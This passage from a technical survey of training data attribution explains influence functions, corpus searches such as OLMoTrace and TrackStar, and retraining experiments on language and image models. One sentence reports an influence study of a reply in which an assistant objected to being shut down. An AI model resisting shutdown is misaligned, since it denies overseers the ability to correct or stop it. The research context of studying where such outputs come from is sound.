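People mostly want to explain the behaviour of a finished assistant, but the influence formula describes one round of training on one dataset. After post-training, the weights are no longer near a minimum of the pretraining loss, and the model may have partly forgotten what it learned earlier. Pooling the pretraining and post-training data doesn't help, as Bae, Lin and colleagues point out, because the formula would then require the final weights to be optimal for all the data at once. Grosse and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating influences on the pretrained model, even when the query was a reply from a fine-tuned assistant.

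Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, proposed a formula that goes through both stages, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended it to language models in which fine-tuning changes all the weights. They assume that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained weights $\theta^{\text{pt}}$, and describe it as minimising

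$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the tie. Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating, as before, shows how a small shift in the pretrained weights carries over to the fine-tuned weights $\theta^{\text{ft}}$:

$$d\theta^{\text{ft}} = \alpha\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,d\theta^{\text{pt}}$$

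The ordinary influence function gives the shift in the pretrained weights. Putting the two together, and dropping constants that don't affect the ranking, Bao and colleagues score a pretraining document $z$ by

$$\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

The new factor shrinks the pretraining document's effect more in directions where the fine-tuning loss has higher curvature. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a share $\alpha/(\sigma+\alpha)$ of the effect survives. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma = 9$ that is a tenth, while in a flat direction all of it survives. SOURCE treats fine-tuning as a later segment of the run and gets a similar factor, with a surviving share of $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. In both methods, fine-tuning erases a document's effect mainly in directions where the fine-tuning loss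 has high curvature.

Bao and colleagues use EK-FAC for both Hessians and apply the method to dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-following model with about three billion weights. To save computation, they score only documents that resemble the query in meaning, so they would miss an influential document on an unrelated subject. The penalty tying the model to its pretrained weights is also an assumption added afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include it, and researchers have to choose $\alpha$.

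Reinforcement learning is harder still to fit into this scheme. Both formulas treat the later training data as fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, which would have been different if it had been pretrained on a different corpus. A pretraining document can therefore affect the assistant through the text used in later training as well as through the starting weights, and neither formula includes the effect through the text.

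## What searches over whole training corpora have found

Searching a corpus for the words of an output is simpler than estimating influence. A text search uses only the output and the corpus, so it would return the same documents whichever model had written the output. Such searches now cover trillions of tokens, far more than any of the influence searches described below.

### Searching for the same words

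BM25, a standard formula for text search, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In a common version, a word $w$ that occurs in $n_w$ of the corpus's $C$ documents has the weight

$$\ln\left(\frac{C - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

In a corpus of 365 million documents, a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.69, and a word found in a thousand has a weight of 12.8. A document's score is the sum of the weights of the words it shares with the query, regardless of their order. The score usually also includes a small bonus for repetition and a correction for length.

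Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, search for exact phrases instead. Their system covers the complete training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. For the 32-billion-weight assistant that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, over 99 per cent of them from pretraining. Given a reply, the system works as follows:

1. It finds every stretch of the reply that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer such stretch. A stretch may not run past a full stop or a line break.
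2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. For a reply of 450 tokens it keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, picking at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, with the user's prompt and the reply together as the query.

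The first step is fast because the index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the reply, the program looks up where the reply from that word onward would fall in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries must contain the longest match, so one lookup per starting word is enough. In a test on 98 conversations, tracing a reply took 4.5 seconds on average.

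A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model learned it there. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace finds documents with the same words. Removing all of those documents might not change the model's answer if other pages give the same fact in different words. In another example, the model solves a competition mathematics problem, and the line of its working that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears verbatim in the post-training data. The match would look the same whether the model recalled that line or applied the general formula.

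Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence that the output is true. Many of the documents are only loosely related to the conversation. When a language model rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the top document scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50.

An exact search is more conclusive when it finds nothing than when it finds a match. If a sentence occurs nowhere in the complete training data, the model can't have copied it whole, though it may still have paraphrased a document or copied it with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the exact match, so only short pieces of a longer snippet still match, and many files share those pieces. OLMoTrace did better than the rival method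 on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse on snippets longer than 15, because it no longer ranked the true source first.

The system can also measure how much of a reply overlaps with the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to moral judgements that OLMo 2 gave in several languages and found little word-for-word overlap in any of them, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. Of the tokens that did match, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in the decision itself. The low figure for decisions is weaker evidence against copying, since a decision takes far fewer words than the reasoning that leads to it.

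### Searching for similar meaning

To find paraphrases, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes using this method to search for test questions that had leaked into the training data of Olmo 3. The search covered all of three post-training datasets but only 1 per cent of the pretraining and midtraining data. If twenty relevant documents are spread through a corpus, a 1 per cent sample has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one of them.

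Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, comes with a similarity search over its whole pretraining corpus. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the search in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. While preparing the training data, they used a separate embedding model to compute 1,024 numbers for each of about 11 billion passages, which total 1.5 trillion tokens. At full precision these numbers would take up 45 terabytes, so the team compressed them into an 808-gigabyte index. When Steerling writes a passage, the system averages the model's internal state over it. A small trained network converts the average into the embedding model's format, and the system returns the training passages with the most similar numbers.

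Madsen and colleagues list this search under "training data attribution", but they call it a scalable proxy for influence and state that it does not estimate the causal effect of removing a training example. The query comes from Steerling's own internal state, so the search partly reflects how the model represents what it wrote. But the calculation does not use any information about how a training passage changed the weights, so the search would miss a passage that changed them a great deal without resembling the output.

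They also report a recall of 96.8 per cent. They took 1,000 passages from the index, searched for each one, and counted how often the passage itself came back among the top ten results. The figure shows that compression did little damage to the index. It does not measure the share of true sources that the search finds, because nobody knows what the true sources are.

### Influence searches over samples

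Influence searches require far more computation. Ranking an entire pretraining corpus for a single query takes about as much as pretraining the model, so the early searches on large models scored only samples of the corpus.

Grosse and colleagues ran their search in 2023 on four Anthropic models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. For most queries they scored at least ten million 512-token sequences (about 5 billion tokens) from the pretraining data, without filtering them first. For some queries they scored only the 10,000 sequences that a variant of BM25 ranked highest, which misses influential text that shares few words with the query.

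A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would raise the probability of the whole reply by a factor of 2.7. For the eight queries plotted on the largest model, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. Influence was still uneven. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the query. That top 1 per cent is 100,000 of the ten million sequences, so these replies seem to draw on a very large number of documents.

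The kind of document that was most influential changed with model size. One query was an assistant's refusal to trade a little harm for more helpfulness, in which it warned of a "race to the bottom". For the smallest model, the top sequence was a complaint about online misinformation that used the same phrase. For the largest, it was a discussion of how to design a learning robot's goals so that it doesn't damage things as it explores. The same trend appeared across languages, with English documents having almost no influence on translated queries in the smallest model and more in each larger one. The trend also appeared for a reply in which the assistant objected to being shut down, where the largest model's top results included science fiction.

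Grosse and colleagues also restricted the calculation to some of the model's layers. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", pages that mention that index ranked high in the lower and upper layers, while a page about other economic indicators, such as consumer confidence, ranked high in the middle layers.

The researchers found no clear case of an ordinary reply copying a sentence or the flow of a paragraph. To check that the method could detect copying, they ran it on six famous passages that the models could recite, and the top results all contained the passage. The top document for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, but a low score is expected because the line is all over the web and one more copy would add almost nothing. The search handled word order less well, with scores falling to near zero when a document gave the answer before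 the words of the question.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to ask whether models solve mathematical problems by recalling answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and scored a sample of 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) spread evenly over training. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple linear equations.

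If a model recalls an answer, documents containing that answer should rank near the top. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero, even counting answers whose steps were spread across several documents.

Text showing how to do that kind of problem ranked highly instead. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. Pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common near the top as chance would predict. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the numbers in the questions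 differed. There was mostly no such correlation for factual questions, or for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents and apply them to new numbers.

Ruis and colleagues also discuss the opposite explanation, that the models may rely on specific documents for reasoning, but ones so rare that the sample missed them. Their best reply is that the sample contained many of the answers, which didn't rank highly. That holds for arithmetic, where they found steps of the answers for 13 of 20 questions. For slopes and equations, they found only three steps in the part of the sample they checked, so the absence of answers from the top 500 is weak evidence against this explanation. For those two tasks, the case for procedures depends on the correlations and on what the top documents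 contain. They describe their result as evidence, not proof.

The scores also leave out fine-tuning. The replies came from fine-tuned versions of the models, while the document gradients came from the versions before fine-tuning. If the models learned from fine-tuning examples to lay out their working step by step, this search could not detect it.

### Stating a fact and making it more likely

The TrackStar search by Chang and colleagues did cover a full corpus. For each query, they scored every passage of English C4, the public collection of web text on which they had trained their model. They also ran many more queries than the earlier studies, covering 5,415 facts such as which country Carleton College is in.

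They judged each ranking in two ways. They checked whether the top passages supported the fact using a separate language model, trained to recognise when one text implies another, that was wrong about one time in eight. They measured the passages' effect on the model being studied with their tail-patch test, which gives that model one extra training step on a retrieved passage and records the change in the answer's probability. They averaged this change over the top ten passages. The table gives the results for TrackStar, BM25, an embedding search called Gecko, and a plain product of gradients. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if a supporting passage always comes first and 0.5 if the first supporting passage always comes second.

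| Method | Supporting passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Gain in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% of facts | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Plain gradient product | 1.5% | 0.003 | 0.04 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues knew which sentences stated each fact. Training on those raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose, so BM25's smaller effect wasn't due to picking poor passages.

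The documents that state a fact are often not the ones that make a model more likely to give it. Chang and colleagues examined the passages TrackStar retrieved to see why. Many mentioned the answer without stating the fact, which may make the model more likely to give that answer to any question of the kind. Others supported a guess. When the question was about the native language of a Dutchman with a long name, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. When it was about the city where someone with the first name Alemayehu died, the top passage was about a different person with that name, and the name alone makes Addis Ababa a reasonable guess.

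Other passages were irrelevant. The top result for the city where Cadillac was founded was an announcement for a podcast about comics and films. Chang and colleagues suspect this happens because the method adds up gradients over a whole passage, so many weak signals in a long or repetitive text can outweigh one relevant sentence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) gives a similar explanation, based on a benchmark where BM25 succeeded and most gradient methods failed.

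The queries in the comparison consist largely of names, which favours BM25. The one-step test favours TrackStar, because the effect of a single training step depends on how well the passage's gradient lines up with the query's, and TrackStar measures roughly that. This advantage doesn't guarantee a good result. The plain gradient product should have done well for the same reason, but it mostly retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

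Because the extra step comes at the end of training, a page stating a common fact may have little effect in this test, even if such pages originally taught the model the fact. The 21st document in the invented example had little effect for the same reason. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason supporting passages became rarer among the top results for the most common facts. More generally, Matlin and colleagues point out that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next. Conversely, examples that would have little effect now may have influenced the model earlier, so Chang and colleagues' result doesn't show that pages stating a fact were unimportant when the model learned it.

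The gap between support and influence narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, because TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often. The search could also help to explain errors. Chang and colleagues searched for the sources of 1,592 model answers that had been marked wrong, and found a supporting passage for 28.5 per cent of them. Many of these supported answers were correct. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's job as actor, which is true, but the reference answer was comedian.

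### How much text each search covered

Scoring a full corpus by influence is easiest with a small model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a search over all 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences used to train five models with 67 million weights each. The experimenters looked for sentences that help a model learn a rule of grammar without being direct examples of it. The models were small enough that the experimenters could train new ones without the sentences they found.

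| Search | Model size (weights) | Text scored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, exact phrases | 32 billion | 4.6 trillion tokens | Full corpus, all stages |
| Madsen and colleagues, similar meaning | 8 billion | 1.5 trillion tokens | Full pretraining corpus |
| Chang and colleagues, influence | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens | Full corpus |
| *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, influence | 67 million | 2.4 million sentences | Full corpus |
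| Grosse and colleagues, influence | 810 million to 52 billion | About 5 billion tokens, or 10,000 filtered sequences per query | Sample |
| Ruis and colleagues, influence | 7 and 35 billion | 2.5 billion tokens | Sample |

A sample can show what kind of document tends to be influential, but it is a poor way to find a particular source. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens from Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion would contain about one token in 2,400, so the chance of it including any of twenty given documents would be under 1 per cent. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most queries, a sample of 5 million sequences would contain at least ten as influential as the top ten from their filtered search. That was enough to study general patterns, but they still expected to have missed sequences more influential than any they found.

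Newer methods need fewer computing resources. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), LoRIF has extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion weights. LoRIF stores each shortened gradient as the product of two smaller pieces, and the version used in *Follow the Gradient* keeps 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The software is also more widely available, because Quirke and colleagues included the first open-source version of TrackStar in their Bergson library in June 2026.

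### Interpreting the top of a ranking

A search returns a list of scored documents, and someone then has to decide what they have in common with the output. People are good at finding connections. Grosse and colleagues paid readers to explain how the top sequences for each of seven queries related to that query, and the readers judged most of the sequences relevant. But they saw only high-scoring sequences, so their answers don't show how often they would have found a connection to a randomly chosen sequence.

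Researchers also filter or rescale the rankings before interpreting them. Grosse and colleagues noticed that a sequence often looked irrelevant when a few of its tokens carried nearly all the influence, so they generally left such sequences out of the examples they showed. They say it is unclear whether these were errors or real effects that make no sense to a human reader. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the size of the document's gradient to remove some of the noise. These choices are reasonable, but they make the top documents look more meaningful than the raw ranking would. Statistics computed over all the scores, such as the correlations between reasoning questions, are less affected by this problem than striking examples are.

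The scores may also be a poor guide to behaviour, because both studies estimated effects on the probability of one particular reply, which can change without the model giving a different answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests on fine-tuned models. One reason they give is that a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. A high score is therefore a reason to test a document by training a model with and without it.

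### Which corpora outsiders can search

Most developers keep their training data private. Grosse and colleagues worked with Anthropic's own models, and Ruis and colleagues depended on Cohere's proprietary data, so outsiders can't repeat either search. Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own model on public text. OLMoTrace would work for any model, but whoever runs it needs the training data.

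This is why so much of the recent work uses the OLMo family. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists what is public for OLMo 2: web pages, code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopaedias for pretraining, a partly overlapping selection for midtraining, and the curated data for each step of post-training. OLMoTrace indexes a source used in both pretraining and midtraining only once, under pretraining, so a match can't show at which stage the model learned from it. The attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning are also training text, but a published set of prompts doesn't include them.

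Even with open models, researchers may search the wrong text. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) describes a search for the data behind the confidence that OLMo models express in their answers. Indexing the pretraining corpus was too large a job, so the researchers used a public index of a corpus called Dolma v1.7. They list Dolma v1.7 as the pretraining data of OLMo 2, but Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute that built the model, list a different mixture. If Liu and colleagues are right, the search covered a related corpus and could have missed documents that the model trained on.

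When a model's training data is private, researchers can only search a stand-in corpus. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how to stop models from reciting their training text. For OLMo-7B, the researchers could look up the recited passages in the model's own corpus. Meta has not released Llama 2's corpus, so for that model they used a public collection called SlimPajama. They therefore describe the passages Llama 2 reproduced as continuations of SlimPajama text, not as confirmed training examples.

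## Training again with documents removed or changed

An attribution score estimates how a model would have behaved with different training data. Training the model again on the changed data measures this directly. But every measurement requires a training run, and two models trained on identical data can differ by chance. The experimenter also has to find the relevant documents, often among millions of others, before removing them.

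### One row of one batch

The smallest experiment of this kind changes one piece of text at one step. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of the 124-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch, each on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each run took 9,536 steps, with 256 rows of 1,024 tokens per batch. In 24 of the runs, they replaced one row of the batch at step 200 with a fixed text that included a 194-token passage.

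In eight of these runs, the passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on part of the Beatles' 1964 world tour. In another eight it was an invented account of a session pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and in the other eight it was random keyboard characters. A further eight runs kept the original row. The corpus mentions Nicol by his full name four times and doesn't mention Harrington.

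The runs came in sets of four, one for each condition, and each set shared a seed. The weights within a set were identical until step 200, which Speck and Shepard confirmed by comparing hashes of the saved weights. Training after that was deterministic, so any later difference within a set comes from the changed row.

To test whether the model had learned a passage, Speck and Shepard compared its loss on that passage in the run trained on it with its loss in the run trained on the other prose passage. Fifty steps after the change, training on the passage had lowered the loss by 0.039 nats per token for Harrington and 0.044 for Nicol (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The loss was lower for both passages in all eight seeds. A reduction of 0.039 means the model gave each correct token about 4 per cent more probability, on average. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard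 could not detect a difference for either passage.

The strength of this second result depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect four times out of five. At the end of training, this was 0.025 for the Harrington passage and 0.079 for the Nicol passage. The early Harrington effect of 0.039 almost certainly shrank, because the experiment would probably have detected it if it had lasted. The Nicol effect of 0.044 could have lasted undiminished without being detected. Neither result shows that the final effect was zero, and Speck and Shepard had not planned this comparison in advance.

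Comparing a changed run with its unchanged twin would have been misleading, because any change to a row slightly alters the course of training. At the end of training, one group of runs differed from their twins by 0.052 on a passage they had not been trained on, which is more than the early effect of training on it. The weights of the changed runs ended 44 per cent as far from those of their twins as the weights of runs with different seeds ended from each other. This distance was about the same whether the row contained prose or random characters, so it is a poor measure of what the model learned from the row.

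The experiment covers one small model and one early point in training, with more than 9,000 steps left. The effect of a passage that appeared near the end of training would have had less time to fade.

### Repeating part of a training run

Larger changes are affordable if the experimenter repeats only part of the training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a recipe for this:

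1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour at a given point in training, such as facts it has just learned.
2. Search the text from the steps just before that point for documents that match those questions.
3. Replace or edit the matching documents, go back to the checkpoint before those steps and train on the changed text.
4. Compare the result with a repeat of the same steps on the original text.

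Nadkarni and colleagues applied it to OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion weights, repeating 500 or 150 steps from early in pretraining. Their first case study was about simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A document matched if it mentioned both parts of the fact. They replaced the matching documents, 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of all documents in the text, with unrelated ones of nearly always the same length. Accuracy fell but stayed between 31 and 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer of that kind.

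Replacing every document that mentioned either France or Paris did bring accuracy down to that baseline. This replaced 17 to 44 per cent of the documents, depending on the model and the steps. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the drop did not come from general damage to the model. In the reverse experiment, moving documents that mentioned both parts of a fact to an earlier point in training made the model learn some of the facts sooner.

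In the study of gender bias, each model had to say which of two occupations in a sentence a pronoun referred to. The researchers chose sentences that the model got right when the pronoun fitted a stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then changed "he" to "she", or "she" to "he", in training documents that mentioned the stereotyped occupations. This altered at most 0.7 per cent of the tokens and narrowed the accuracy gap in both models, for stereotypes of both men and women. The test sets were small, with 18 to 91 pairs of sentences.

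Multiple-choice questions often have no pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues searched with BM25 and embeddings instead, then replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question. The table gives percentage accuracy on three standard knowledge tests. The last column is the score for always choosing the most common answer.

| Test | Model size (weights) | Original text repeated | BM25 matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced | Baseline |
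|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |

The "original text repeated" column shows why the fourth step is necessary. The researchers chose only questions that the original models had answered correctly. Yet models trained again from the same checkpoint, on the same text in the same order, answered only 78 to 90 per cent of them correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation between repeats to the way training divides its calculations among many processors. Someone who compared the edited run with the original run would have wrongly attributed up to 22 percentage points of the drop to the missing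 documents.

Every intervention lowered accuracy, but none of the searches found enough documents to explain all of the models' accuracy. One possible reason is that the model had already partly learned the answers from earlier text, which the experiment did not change. The searches were also imprecise. GPT-5 judged that between 10 and 61 per cent of a sample of the matched documents, depending on the test and the search method, contained enough information to answer the question. The searches may also have missed documents that gave the answer in other words. The remaining accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models could learn these answers without being trained on text that contained them.

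### Filtering out a grammatical construction

Researchers can be more certain of removing nearly all the examples when the examples have a recognisable form. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, filtered a corpus for phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are grammatical even though "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun. They used BabyLM, a 100-million-word corpus about the size of a person's exposure to language, and found 2,448 examples in its 11.5 million utterances. They then trained small models from scratch on different versions of the corpus, with three seeds for each version. Whenever they removed text, they repeated other parts of the corpus so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

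The test used about 2,000 phrases of this kind that were not in the corpus. A model got a phrase right if it preferred it to four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" or the original phrase without "a". Random choice would succeed 6.25 per cent of the time. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70 per cent, and models trained without the 2,448 examples still scored 47 per cent.

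Misra and Mahowald then looked for what these models were learning from. They suspected phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, like "a few days" or "six months is a long time". Removing those as well made the correct test phrases 36.5 per cent less likely on average. Removing as much random text as their largest filter took out had a smaller effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look more like the construction, made almost no difference.

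Removing the related phrases mattered less when the corpus still included direct examples of the construction. The direct and indirect evidence partly substitute for each other, as the twenty documents did in the invented example, so an experimenter who removed only one kind would underestimate its importance.

The filter might have missed some examples. Misra and Mahowald checked a sample by hand and found that it had caught 17 out of 18, which suggests that about 140 remained in the corpus. To see whether these could explain the result, they replaced 300 of the real examples with ones in an ungrammatical order, such as "five beautiful a days". If a few hundred examples were enough to teach a construction, the models should have learned the false one, but their scores hardly changed. This is good evidence but not quite a fair comparison, since a real construction has support from the rest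 of English and might need fewer examples. In a more informative comparison, models that saw the false order in place of every real example scored only 37 per cent on it, less than the 47 per cent that other models scored on the real construction after its examples were filtered out.

Misra and Mahowald cite similar studies that filter or modify a corpus to investigate subject–verb agreement and the English passive. Topics are harder to filter than grammatical patterns, because a document can discuss a topic without using any predictable phrase. This complicates experiments that remove text about AI, for example.

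### Removing an artist from an image generator

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) of MIT removed each image, person or artist in turn from the training data of diffusion models. These models produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If two models start from the same noise, and only one was trained on a certain artist's work, the difference between their pictures shows how much that work affected the result. For each picture, Dai and Gifford looked for the removal that changed it most, and they call the size of that change the counterfactual radius.

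Dai and Gifford built each generator out of several smaller diffusion models and averaged their outputs, because training a new model for every artist would have taken too much computation. They trained a different combination of these components on each artist's work. To remove an artist, they switched off the components trained on that artist's work, which still left at least one component trained on the work of each other artist. The method needs few components, since twelve can form 924 different combinations of six, which would be enough for the 744 artists in one of their collections.

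They built 24 generators, with training sets of between 256 and 162,770 images. The counterfactual radius shrank as the training set grew, whether they removed single images, all the photographs of one person or all the work of one artist. Each removal takes away a smaller share of a larger training set, so they ran another test in which they always removed one ninety-sixth of the data, and the radius still shrank as the set grew. In a test with black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 14 out of 3,731 generated pictures stayed exactly the same whatever they removed.

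Dai and Gifford checked the method by training 1,282 ordinary models, 1,280 of them with one image missing. These models trained on only 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, so the results for large training sets still depend on the generators built from components. An average of several models could be less sensitive to one artist than a single model, because some of the components were not trained on that artist's work. Ordinary generators might therefore be more attributable than the averaged ones at the same size, even if the trend is the same.

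In the WebWire press release *When AI art has no author*, Dai argues that a piece of data did not affect an output if the output stays the same without it. If this is true of every piece, he says, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. But a piece of data can contribute without being necessary, as each of the twenty documents in the invented example does. Dai and Gifford's own explanation is similar. They suspect that large training sets contain every important feature many times over, and they expect other kinds of model to behave the same way. If so, deleting duplicates from the training data could make outputs easier to attribute.

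The paper limits its claim to removing one image, person or artist at a time, and says attribution to larger groups may work. It also mentions an exception from earlier research, which found that commercial-scale generators produce near-identical copies of training images about once in a million pictures.

### Training on random subsets

To measure what groups of examples do, researchers can train on many random subsets of the data. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. They trained image classifiers on random subsets and recorded how confidently each classifier recognised a given test image. Then they fitted a linear formula to the results:

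$$f(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Here $S$ is the subset, $f(S)$ is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one, and $\theta_i$ is the estimated effect of including training image $i$. This formula is the datamodel of that test image. The fitting procedure favours setting most of the $\theta_i$ to zero, because most training images should have no effect on any given test image.

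Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the data. Each classifier provides evidence about every training image, since about half of them were trained on any given image. The same classifiers can be used for all the test images. The correlation between the predicted and average actual results was above 0.99 on new random subsets.

Datamodels also identified small groups of training images on which a prediction depended. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, under 0.4 per cent of the data, made newly trained classifiers get the test image wrong. Classifiers are not image generators, but the result shows that removing a small group of images can change a prediction even when the training set is large.

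The effect of a training example in a datamodel depends on the size of the subsets, as do the memorisation scores of Zhang and colleagues. In the invented example, one document would have an effect of 0.027 if each subset contained half the data. A datamodel also describes the average over many seeds, so it cannot explain a quirk of one trained model. Explaining such a quirk requires a controlled repeat like Speck and Shepard's.

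According to *DsDm* (2024), this kind of regression finds the best linear formula if there are enough training runs, but the runs take a lot of computing time. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier takes 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so 300,000 runs take about 59 days of processor time. Speck and Shepard's small GPT-2 runs took 9.8 hours each. At that rate, 300,000 runs one after another would take more than 330 years.

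### Scoring attribution methods against retraining

A few hundred runs on random subsets are too few to fit a good datamodel, but they can still test an attribution method that doesn't require retraining. Some researchers grade influence functions by filtering out the documents that score highest and training again. A more standard test is the linear datamodeling score, which Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe as follows:

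1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train several models with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs for a query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by these sums and by the models' average outputs, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Average the correlation over many queries.

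A score of 1 would mean that the attribution method always puts the subsets in the right order.

However, the score only tests predictions made by adding up the effects of individual examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that sets of examples can have different joint effects even when the examples' individual scores are the same. Suppose, in the earlier example about the birthplace of a book's author, that each of the two facts the model needs is in two documents. There are six possible pairs of documents, and only four of them contain both facts. The four documents are equally useful on average, so any method that adds up their individual effects predicts the same result for all six pairs.

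Chance differences between training runs also lower the score. Suppose that an attribution method would have a correlation of $\rho$ with the models' outputs if the experimenter could average over infinitely many seeds. With $R$ seeds per subset, the expected correlation is

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. Vary and colleagues estimated a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. With one seed per subset, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only 0.48, and with five seeds 0.77. For two language tasks, using the models BERT and GPT-2, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39, so a perfect method would reach 0.92 and 0.85 with a single seed. A low score can therefore come from noisy retraining as well as from a bad method.

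Adding more subsets doesn't solve this problem, since every output still contains the same amount of noise. But the differences between two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct the correlation. Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed score with between a fifth and half as many training runs.

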